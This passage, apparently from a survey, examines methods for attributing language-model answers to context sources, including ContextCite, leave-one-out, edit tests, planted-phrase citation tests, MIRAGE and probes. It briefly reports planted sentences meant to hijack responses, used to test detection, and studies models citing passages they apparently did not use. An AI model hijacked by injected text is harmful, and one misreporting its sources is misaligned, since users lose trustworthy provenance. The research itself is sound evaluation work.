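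A ContextCite weight is closer to a Shapley value than to a leave-one-out score, because it averages a sentence's effect over many contexts in which other sentences are missing. In the Harnwick example, the coin flips would remove both sources in about 8 of 32 runs, so the method would detect that the year depends on them. Fitting the formula to the four probabilities in the table, without LASSO's shrinkage, gives weights of about 2.7 for the history page and 2.5 for the guide.

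The fit isn't good, however. It predicts probabilities of 0.98 with both sources, 0.83 and 0.81 with only one, and 0.26 with neither. A linear formula can't express that either source alone has nearly the same effect as both together.

More copies make this much worse. If ten pages give the year, the coins remove all ten in an average of one run out of 1,024. The chance of that happening at least once in 32 runs is only about 3%, so all ten pages would probably score close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to have trouble when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few runs out of the fitting and checking whether the formula predicts them.

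Their paper includes two tests for judging any set of scores:

- **Top-k log-probability drop.** Remove the k sources with the highest scores and measure how far the log-probability of the original statement falls. A larger drop means that the method found more important sources.
- **Linear datamodeling score (LDS).** Remove random sets of sources. For each set, predict the effect by adding up the scores of the sources that remain, and then measure the actual probability. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results, so it is 1 if the predictions put all the sets in the right order.

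Each test can mislead, as the Harnwick example shows. Removing the top source lowers the log-probability by only 0.02, which makes the scores look worthless, but removing the top two lowers it by 2.25. The LDS is a perfect 1 because the formula ranks the four combinations correctly, even though the probabilities it predicts are well off.

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. With just 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights, which measure how strongly the model links one token to another, did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

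They also planted sentences in the context that were meant to hijack the response. ContextCite ranked the planted sentence first more than 95% of the time, though some of the test sets had only about 20 cases. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the top score to a genuine sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The researchers found that the model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite may have been right. If so, the genuine sentence strongly influenced the response without supporting anything in it.

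Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, reran ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and two newer models. Its LDS on the same three datasets ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.77 to 0.90 for Qwen3-32B, so the method still predicts the effects of random removals well. They point out that this test favors ContextCite because ContextCite fits its scores to random removals. The top-1 drop similarly favors leave-one-out.

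Most later work tries to get similar scores with less computation. Tang and colleagues mention AT2, for instance, which learns from removal experiments how to combine a model's attention weights, so it doesn't have to repeat the removals for every new answer.

### Is the cited text necessary, and is it sufficient?

Instead of scoring every source, one can start from the sources that an answer cites and test those. SelfCite, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2025 for training models to cite better, uses a pair of tests:

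- Necessity: does removing the cited text lower the probability of the answer?
- Sufficiency: does keeping only the cited text preserve that probability?

If the Harnwick answer cites only the history page, the citation fails the first test, because removing the page lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.93. It passes the second, because the probability is 0.94 with the page alone. If the answer cites both the history page and the guide, the citations pass both tests. When a source is sufficient but not necessary, something else could probably have supplied the same information.

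The opposite result, where a source is necessary but not sufficient, is typical of a claim that combines sources. A model can't work out how long the bridge took to build from the opening date alone, but it can't do the calculation without that date either.

Sufficiency can be misleading without a baseline. The informed model answers 1932 with a probability of about 0.94 given no sources at all, so even the card club's page would appear sufficient. Trinh and colleagues deal with this by comparing each result with the model's accuracy when it has no context. They take the sources that a method ranks highest and compute

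removal impact = (accuracy with everything − accuracy without the top sources) / G

keep-only score = (accuracy with only the top sources − accuracy with no context) / G

where G is the accuracy with everything minus the accuracy with no context, or the total gain from the context.

They applied the two formulas to multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages. For Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first had a keep-only score of 0.57 and a removal impact of 0.07, meaning that it produced more than half of the gain on its own, but removing it reduced the gain by only 7%. For TracLLM, a method that combines leave-one-out with tests of passages on their own, the top three passages produced the entire gain by themselves, and removing them eliminated 44% of it. The remaining passages evidently contained much of the same information.

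### How existing knowledge hides a source's effect

A model's weights can duplicate a source, just as another page can, but testers can't delete the copy in the weights. Trinh and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how that copy affects the scores.

They trained copies of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. For each of 1,987 questions, they assembled a context from three passages in that collection and three from another collection that the copies had not been trained on. When the models answered without any context, training raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

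Next, they scored the passages for the original models and the trained copies, using ContextCite, TracLLM, AttriBoT (a faster form of leave-one-out) and TokenShapley, which computes a kind of Shapley value from the model's internal states. Scores from the first three methods shifted downward after training, as one would expect if the models now needed the passages less, but TokenShapley's scores hardly changed.

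The rankings changed too. Trinh and colleagues compared them with a measure that depends mostly on the top few places and equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The rankings from the original model and its trained copy scored between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the model and the method. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.31 on average by the same formula, so in the worst cases the old and new rankings agreed only slightly more than random ones would.

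Finally, they adapted each method to label a passage as either new to the trained model or already in its weights. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing, since half the passages were of each kind.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods fail when the context overlaps with what the model has already learned, because a passage that contributes to a correct answer should keep a high score wherever else the knowledge is stored. That is a reasonable goal, but leave-one-out measures a passage's influence through the context. If training on the history page means that a model can answer without it, that influence really has fallen, and an unchanged score would be wrong. The experiment does show that a low score can't be taken to mean the passage was no help, and that the scores can't be used to identify which passages the model had already learned.

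The low agreement between rankings is harder to interpret, because a trivial change can reorder passages whose scores are nearly equal. Ranking the passages twice for the same model, with new random removals if the method uses them, would show how much of the disagreement arises without any training.

Masking matters in practice if a developer uses these scores as a reward, a concern Trinh and colleagues raise about SelfCite. A necessity test gives the informed model almost no credit for citing the history page, even though a reader would need it to check the year.

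### Can the scores be made cheaper?

Leave-one-out takes many passes through the model when the context is long. In the longest-context question dataset that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, contexts averaged 166 sentences. The longest had 872, so leave-one-out would take 873 passes for one answer.

Liu and colleagues reduce the cost with several shortcuts, which they call AttriBoT:

- **Reuse earlier work.** When the model processes a context with the tenth sentence missing, its calculations for the first nine are the same as before. Storing them should halve the work, and in practice made it about 1.6 times as fast.
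- **Remove paragraphs first.** Only the paragraphs whose removal matters get a test sentence by sentence. On one set of questions, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of its sentences.
- **Use a smaller model.** The large model writes the answer, and a small relative computes the scores. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter one.

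Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast, with some loss of accuracy. Using a small model is the riskiest shortcut for studying influence, because a smaller model usually knows less and may depend heavily on a page that the large model could have done without. The correlations come from questions where the model had the relevant documents in its context, so they are weak evidence about cases where it could have answered from memory.

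Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, also remove sentences at random, but use the results of earlier runs to guide the choice. Their method starts with a rough estimate of each sentence's weight and the uncertainty of that estimate. In each round, it randomly draws a plausible set of weights from these estimates, runs the model on only the sentences with positive weights, and updates the estimates. Over time, it tries combinations that look promising more often.

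With 40 runs per answer on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the sentence that the new method ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 0.521 on a set of questions that each require several documents. The drop was 0.475 with SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, and 0.429 with ContextCite. On news summaries, the new method and SHAP were practically tied. Pan and colleagues report that their method needs up to 30% fewer runs to produce scores of the same quality, but they acknowledge that the older methods may do better when there is no limit on runs.

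Pan and colleagues' comparison of the older methods contradicts that of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that ContextCite beat a version of SHAP, especially with few runs. Pan and colleagues used a different measure of the model's output for ContextCite than for the other two methods, which may explain the disagreement. I would not choose between ContextCite and SHAP on this evidence.

There is also a theoretical result on how few runs could ever be enough. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number needn't grow with the length of the context. To estimate every leave-one-out value with an error proportional to ε, their algorithm needs a number of calls to the model on the order of

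√(log(1/ε)) / ε

For ε = 0.01 this is about 215, and for ε = 0.005 about 460, each multiplied by a constant. The figure is the same whether the context has ten thousand tokens or a million. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm turns many tokens down slightly at once, in random proportions, and uses calculus to separate their effects. The investigator must therefore be able to compute derivatives through the model, which rules out models available only through an ordinary API. The output must also respond smoothly as tokens fade out, a property that Liaw and colleagues call stability and assume in the proof.

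So far, they have tried it only on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with twelve short passages and a question about the color that a heat-sensitive coating turns. They found measurements consistent with stability, but they call the experiment a proof of concept and note that with twelve passages it may be faster to remove each one in turn. It is not yet known whether large models with long contexts are stable enough.

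AttriBoT and the sketching algorithm both estimate leave-one-out scores, so even if their estimates were exact, the history page and the guide would score near zero.

### What does a near-zero score prove?

A leave-one-out score near zero, from an experiment with little noise, means that this model would have been about as likely to give this answer if only this source had been missing. Sometimes that is all someone needs to know. For example, if the history page turns out to be wrong and the town withdraws it, a near-zero score means the model will probably keep repeating the error.

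It doesn't prove that the source is irrelevant or fails to support the claim, since neither of those depends on the model. Nor does it prove that the source had no part in producing the answer. There are several ways for a source to score near zero, and a further run can often tell which one applies:

| Possible reason for the low score | Further run | Result that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|
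| Another source gives the same fact | Remove both sources | The probability falls sharply |
| The model knows the fact | Remove every source | The probability stays high |
| An earlier sentence in the answer gives the fact away | Generate the whole answer again without the source | The claim changes or disappears |
| The effect is smaller than the noise | Repeat both versions more often | A small, steady difference appears |

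When the second reason applies, no removal can show whether the model used the history page. A model that can recall the year the bridge opened may still have copied it from the page, just as the earlier model could either recall "Berlin" or copy it from a document. The page would score near zero in both cases.

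## What does altering a source show that removing it does not?

If an investigator removes the history page (source A), a model that copied the year from it and a model that recalled the year from training can both still answer 1932. Changing the page can distinguish them. The investigator replaces "May 1932" with "May 1935", leaves the rest of the context unchanged, and runs the model again. The model is very unlikely to have learned in training that Harnwick Bridge opened in 1935, so if it now answers 1935, it took the year from the page.

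Here are invented results for three models:

| Model | Probability of 1932 with A | Probability of 1932 without A | Probability of 1935 with A edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the year, but could recall it | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Recalls the year | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Recalls the year, but hesitates to answer without a source | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Removing the page gives the same result for the copying model and the recalling model, but editing the year distinguishes them. For the hesitant model, removal gives an influence of 0.75, which is correct but easy to misread, because the page leads this model to answer but the year comes from its weights. Removing a page takes away both its presence and its content, whereas editing one year keeps the page's title, length, position and the rest of its text. If the town had printed the wrong year, the error would have appeared in the copying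 model's answers but rarely in those of the other two.

The effect of the content is again a difference between two probabilities:

content effect = P(1935, with A edited) − P(1935, with A unedited)

The second probability is usually close to zero, but it can be larger if the investigator picks a year that the model tends to guess.

### Removing a text and contradicting it

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, compared the two kinds of test on the same text, a reasoning trace, which is the working that many models write before they answer. A stored trace is part of the context, so researchers can remove or contradict it as they can a source.

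The researchers used questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two documents, and edited the documents to support a different answer. One edit changed the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. A model wrote a reasoning trace from one version of the documents, then answered with that trace and the other version in its context. In the "continued" setup, the trace came after the documents, where the model's own thinking goes. In the "new request" setup, it came before the documents, in a user's message.

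| Model | Accuracy lost without the trace, continued | Accuracy lost without the trace, new request | Followed the documents in a conflict, continued | Followed the documents in a conflict, new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 points | 8.3 points | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 points | 3.7 points | 14.1% | 60.1% |

For gpt-oss-20b, removing the trace lowered accuracy by the same amount in both setups, but the results were very different when the trace and the documents disagreed. In two of the three models, most of that difference came from the order of the texts, so the experiment is weaker evidence about thinking than it might seem. It still shows that the drop in accuracy from deleting a text doesn't reliably predict whether an answer will follow that text when another contradicts it.

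It also shows how an edit test can go wrong. In the continued setup, 65.6% to 87.0% of answers repeated the outdated conclusion, depending on the model and the dataset. Someone who edits source A but reuses the model's stored reasoning would leave 1932 in the context and might wrongly conclude that the page had no influence. To be valid, the test has to make the model regenerate everything that came after the source.

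The same goes for other copies of the fact, such as a photo caption or the tourist guide. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* summarizes the results of such edits with a measure that helps here. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) takes the questions that a model answered correctly before the edit and computes

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

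If 100 such questions produce 20 original answers, 60 substitutes and 20 other responses, the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. It would also be 0.25 with 5 original answers, 15 substitutes and 80 refusals, so a report of the ratio should also give the number of other responses. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models leaned toward the original answer when only some of the retrieved passages had the substitute. After the researchers edited every passage, the ratio was still 2% to 15%.

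### Does a model use a false page as it uses a true one?

An edit test relies on the model treating the altered page as it treated the original. But if the model learned the real year in training, the edit contradicts what it learned, which may make it switch to answering from memory.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied such conflicts with unusually good controls. They asked each model about a fact in several wordings, and kept the fact only if the model consistently gave one answer and rejected the alternative. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. In one absurd passage, a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Depending on the task, the model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, or answer only from its own knowledge.

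Conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge made little difference to copying. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower if the passage absurdly contradicted its knowledge than if it agreed. When it had to answer only from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd contradictions, and 33.7% with plausible ones. So memory and the passage each affected answers that should have come only from the other.

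The 31-point drop can include both cases where the model never used the passage and cases where the conflict led it to disregard the passage. An answer from memory counts as correct when the passage agrees with the model and as an error when the passage contradicts it, so the score can drop even if the model never uses the passage. An edit test has the same ambiguity.

The results for answers from the model's own knowledge show more clearly that the choice of edit matters. Under the same instruction, absurd contradictions pulled far fewer answers away from memory than plausible ones did, and Abbas and colleagues' most distant false dates had a similar effect. Changing 1932 to 1935 is therefore better than changing it to 1732, and trying several years is better still.

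Newer models follow a lone document almost every time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a question preceded by one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often two of them gave the false answer:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False sentence, then the question | 99.1% | 98.4% |
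| Same, after the model had already given its own answer | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge, not the document | 7.6% | 6.1% |

The last row comes from a smaller test of 100 questions, and the paper is a preprint by a single author. Without any document, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 only 62%, so on many questions the models had no correct knowledge for the false sentence to contradict. But on questions about the most popular third of the subjects, both models still gave the false answer 98.7% of the time when the sentence appeared without an earlier answer.

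If a model follows the edited page, its answer depends on the page's content. This doesn't prove that it copied 1932 from the original page. It might have the year from training, compare it with the page, and use the page's year only when the two differ. Even then, the page's content influences the answer, because different content would have produced a different one.

The wording of the question can also change the result. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Rephrasing the question while keeping the false statement the same changed the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory by 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80. An edit test should therefore use the exact prompt of the system under study.

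Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the models the same questions without any false statement. Some small models had almost never answered from memory when a statement named the wrong author of a book. These models couldn't name the author without the statement either, so their answers don't show how they handle a conflict between memory and a source.

Results from invented conflicts also may not carry over to ordinary searches. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 5,490 pairs, each matching a real claim from a fact-checking site with evidence, mostly retrieved from the web. Half of the automatically retrieved evidence was insufficient or took no clear position on the claim. Two popular artificial datasets exaggerated both how strongly models use the context and how often they move away from what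 it says, compared with these pairs. An edit to the history page is good evidence about that page in that context, but success rates from artificial conflicts are a poor estimate of how often search products answer from memory.

### Planting the words of an answer in another passage

Instead of changing the passage that supports a claim, an investigator can copy words from the claim into a different passage and see whether the citation moves. Wallat and colleagues used this test on Command R+ with questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer:

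1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a phrase that has a citation, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to another document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document in its context, and the researchers check whether it now cites that document for the phrase.

They reasoned that a document with a stray "Emperor penguin" at the end shouldn't get a citation, so a citation of it suggests post-rationalization.

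| Where the phrase went | How often the model cited that document |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The old phrase reappeared in the new answer in 63% to 70% of runs. For random documents, there were 116 citations in 936 runs (12%).

These rates don't show how often the model would have cited the same document without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan added this control and subtracted it:

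attributable rate = P(cites the passage, with the words planted) − P(cites the passage, without them)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each claim, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to a passage that the answer hadn't cited. They then had the model answer again, found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original claim, and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

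In this version, the control must be almost exactly zero. Deleting the four words restores the original context, and the model always chose its most likely token, so it would write its original answer again, which didn't cite the passage for the claim.

| Dataset | Origin of the passages | Claims whose citation followed the plant | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
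| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven, which fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The rate for RAGTruth is much lower, and they can't say why. Its answers are longer and its passages come from the web, and four datasets aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

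When words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence, the high raw citation rates result from how the researchers selected the passages. If any citation of the passage counts, the raw rates are 79% to 90%, which without a control looks like very common post-rationalization. But the researchers chose these passages because the original answer cited them, so the control rate, without planting, is 100%. On NQ, citations of the chosen passages fell from 69 of 69 cases before planting to 58 of 69 after.

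If we count only citations for the matching sentence, 0 of those 69 cases have one before planting and 9 (13.0%) have one after. Wallat and colleagues describe checking the citation for the planted phrase, so their 55% may not have this flaw. But without a control run, we can't tell how much of that 55% the planting caused.

### What the Heath Ledger example proves

Altering a source can change which passage a model cites while barely changing its answer. Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Passage 1, from the article on Heath Ledger, said that he played the Joker in Christopher Nolan's 2008 film. Passage 4 summarized an episode of a Batman cartoon and didn't mention him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model cited that passage instead of passage 1 for nearly the same sentence.

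This shows that the choice of citation can depend on surface wording. Khan and Bhuyan go further and say that the model cited a source it had not used. But there are at least three ways to get this result:

- The model recalled Ledger's name from training and then chose a passage with matching words.
- The model read the name in passage 1 but chose the citation by matching words. The claim did come from a source, and only the citation is wrong.
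- The model used the planted words in passage 4 when it wrote the new answer. The citation then points to a passage that did influence the claim.

Even in the last case, passage 4 supports the claim poorly, because the planted fragment stops before naming the role and the episode has nothing to do with the film. But the passage contains part of the claim, and Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have cited it because their prompt told it to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. Wallat and colleagues also say that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

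Replacing Ledger's name in passage 1 with another actor's, while leaving passage 4 unaltered, would help separate these explanations. If the model then named the other actor, it would be taking the name from passage 1, and its later citation of the cartoon would probably be a labeling error. If it still named Ledger, the name more likely came from memory, though the model might also have rejected the new name because it conflicted with what it learned in training. Neither study combined the tests in this way.

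The share of citations that move, 14.0% on NQ, could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of answers that come from memory. A model can answer from memory and keep citing the passage that supports it, or it can take a fact from one passage and then move its citation to another.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both figures come from questions in NQ and from words planted in retrieved passages that the answer hadn't cited. It would be a mistake to conclude that Command R+ is four times as bad as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the experiments differed in several ways:

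| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Command R+, 104 billion parameters, trained to answer from documents | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 7 billion parameters, general-purpose |
| Altered passage | One the model had judged relevant | Any retrieved passage without a citation for any claim |
| Planted words | A phrase to which the model had attached a citation | The four consecutive words with the most characters |
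| Citations allowed | Several for one phrase | Exactly one per sentence |
| Runs counted | Those in which the old phrase reappeared | All |
| Control without planting | None | Zero by construction |

The choice of runs alone could make a large difference. If the old phrase reappeared in two thirds of the runs, 57% of those would be only 38% of all runs. Khan and Bhuyan rejected this filter because their four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted. The model had repeated itself, so a reappearing phrase doesn't show that the planting had any effect.

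The number of citations allowed may matter as much. Command R+ could add the altered document to its citations, whereas Qwen2.5 had to drop the original citation to add the new one. Testing one model under both sets of rules would show how much of the gap comes from those rules.

### Does training for correct answers improve citations?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested the search agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other groups had trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. R-Search also earned rewards for intermediate steps, but none of the agents earned a reward for citing the right passage.

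The table shows how many percentage points each agent's rate of moved citations was above or below the base model's. A negative number is an improvement.

| Dataset | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

None of the improvements is distinguishable from chance. The only statistically significant difference is R-Search's increase on RAGTruth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.8 points. R-Search was also worse than the base model on the other three datasets, but those differences could easily be noise.

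The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about seven points. On NQ, an improvement of that size would have halved the base model's rate, so the experiment could have missed a training effect that prevented a fifth of the moved citations there. On RAGTruth, the base rate is only 2.9%, so a seven-point improvement was impossible. But the estimates there are more precise, and the confidence intervals exclude an improvement of more than 0.7 points for any of the agents.

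These results come from a setting the agents weren't trained for. Khan and Bhuyan turned off searching and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in search results couldn't affect the comparison. An agent that would normally search again may have given up instead. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' results come from partly different questions. The study also didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused R-Search's increase.

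There was little reason to expect the training to improve the agents' citations, since it didn't penalize wrong ones. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing the model during training whenever a citation follows planted words. This would probably make citations less sensitive to stray wording, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model rely on the passages it cites. The planted words in this study always appeared at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore fragments there and still answer from memory.

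## Can the model's internal activity or its own report show which source it used?

Editing the history page (source A) can show whether a model follows it, but the edit may make the model answer from memory instead. Evidence from inside the model could avoid this problem, because much of it can be collected from the original run, with the sources unedited. Researchers need access to the model's internal calculations to collect it, so nearly all of this research uses open models. A much simpler approach is to ask the model where its answer came from.

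A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and components called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform each token's state separately. The numbers that these components produce during a run are its activations. There are four main ways to use this activity as evidence:

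| Evidence | What a researcher does | Does it change the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Reads how strongly a head links the answer to each source token | No |
| Gradients | Calculates how the answer's probability would respond to a tiny change in each source token | No, but it predicts the effect of a tiny change |
| Probes | Trains a small classifier to tell from activations whether an answer came from the context or from memory | No |
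| Patching | Copies activations from one run into another and measures the effect on the output | Yes |

Of the four methods, only patching is an intervention. The other three can suggest where an answer came from, but checking that suggestion requires an intervention.

### Attention weights and gradients

A large attention weight on "1932" in source A means that a head passed on information from that token, but later layers may not use it.

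Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, found a clear case of this. They wrote short contexts for factual questions and changed the answer in each one. One set used a similar answer, such as New York instead of Seattle for the location of the Space Needle, so that the models would copy from the context. The other used an absurd one, such as a dash, so that the models would answer from memory.

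Basu and colleagues found that, in each model they studied, one attention head put most of its weight on the answer in the context. They used this head to identify the source of an answer, and it beat text similarity, a gradient method and asking the model for its source on several sets of questions. But the head also put a high weight on an altered word in the context when the model ignored that word and answered from memory, so a high weight alone does not show that the model used the context.

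Changing the attention weights is a stronger test than reading them. When Basu and colleagues increased the attention to the altered word in several layers, the answer switched from memory to the context on 92% of the questions. This shows that those layers can carry an answer from the context, but not that they did so in any particular unaltered run.

Gradients have a different weakness, because they describe only very small changes. Suppose the probability of 1932 depends on the strength s of the signal from source A, where s is 1 with the page and 0 without it:

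p = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 10s))

The probability is 0.993 with the page and 0.007 without it, so the page's influence is 0.99. But the curve is almost flat at s = 1, where its slope is 0.066. Using the gradient there to estimate the page's influence would give a value too low by a factor of about 15.

### How MIRAGE combines removal and gradients

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use gradients only after a removal test. Their method, MIRAGE, works on a finished answer:

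1. For each token in the answer, compute the model's probabilities for the next token twice, once with the retrieved documents in the context and once without any of them. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay the same.
2. Measure how far the probabilities shift, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up over all possible tokens: KL = Σ P(with) × log(P(with) / P(without)).
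3. Keep the answer tokens with large shifts. By default, the threshold is the average shift in that answer plus one standard deviation.
4. For each of these tokens, find the token the model would have written without the documents. Then put the documents back and calculate how sensitive the gap between the two tokens' probabilities is to each word in the documents.
5. Keep the document words with the largest gradients, such as the top 5%, and cite the documents that contain them.

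For the Harnwick answer, we can treat everything except 1932 as a single alternative for simplicity. The uninformed model gives 1932 a probability of 0.95 with the sources and, say, 0.03 without them, so the shift is about 3.1. The informed model gives it 0.95 with the sources and 0.94 without them, so the shift is about 0.001. MIRAGE should therefore look for a source of the year only in the uninformed model's answer.

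The default threshold can undermine this because it depends on the other shifts in the same answer. Even if all the informed model's shifts are tiny, one may be large enough relative to the others to exceed the threshold. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, and Qi and colleagues also tested one, which they set using 142 human-labeled examples.

The first three steps test the effect of removing all the sources at once, so they give causal evidence that the context mattered for a token. The last two steps use gradients to choose a particular document, so that choice is less certain. Like re-scoring, MIRAGE can underrate a source when the answer repeats a fact it has already stated.

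In the main evaluation of 1,144 examples in five languages, MIRAGE matched human annotations 86.7% of the time with the fixed threshold and 83.4% with the default one. A much larger model that checks whether one text implies another scored 84.2% after machine translation into English. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so the result shows only that MIRAGE can find supporting documents, which may not be the ones the model used to produce the answer.

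In one of their examples, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered a question about library alarms by saying that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. It cited a page about home security, which says that a code can stop a siren that has already gone off. MIRAGE detected no influence from any document on this sentence. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the page doesn't support the sentence. But the model could have misread the page, in which case the page influenced the sentence without supporting it. Removing just that page and generating the answer again would be a better check.

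*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) describes a related method that uses a different measure of the distance between probability distributions and is up to three times as fast as ContextCite.

### What can a probe detect?

A probe learns from examples with known labels, so someone first has to find answers whose origin is certain. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, produced such examples automatically from Wikipedia:

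1. Choose a name in a passage and ask the model about it in three ways without showing the passage. If any attempt produces the name, the model knows it.
2. If the model knows the name, delete it everywhere in the passage. The model can then complete a sentence with that name only from memory.
3. If the model doesn't know the name, leave it in the passage and delete a different one. The model can then get the name only from the context.
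4. Record the model's hidden states as it writes the name.

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main probe blends the hidden states from all the layers into one list of numbers h, and computes the probability that the answer came from memory:

P(memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w, the constant b and the blend of layers. On new examples, this probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 when it used the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 when it used the last token of the name. The score is macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording reveals part of the answer, but not most of it.

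The probe also reached accuracies of 0.92 to nearly 1.00 on two existing sets of questions. One set has passages that contain the answers and the other has no passages, so a program that only detected whether a passage was present would also have done well. Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe classified 92% of those answers as coming from memory.

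Brink and colleagues then tried questions that the model could answer either from memory or from the passage, as the informed model can with the Harnwick question. The probe classified 87.1% of these answers as coming from the context. They conclude that models overwhelmingly default to the context when both sources are available.

That may be true, but the probe can't establish it. The answer was visible in the passage in every training example labeled as context and in none labeled as memory. A probe that had learned only to detect whether the answer was visible would pass the test with irrelevant passages, and it would also classify most answers available from both routes as coming from the context. In another of the paper's tests, the probe's score fell to 0.724 when the correct answer appeared in an otherwise unrelated passage, which suggests that visibility does affect the probe.

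A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that plays no part in what the model writes, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work. So a probe might detect that source A mentions 1932 even if the model produces the year from memory. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal states with and without the context, but they say that their method doesn't certify which source an individual answer used.

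A better test uses passages that contradict the model's memory. On one such set, the probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81, better than an earlier probe trained on conflicts but well below its own scores on examples like its training data. For the 87.1%, one could change the answers in the passages and count how many of the model's answers change with them.

### Do copying and recalling use different components?

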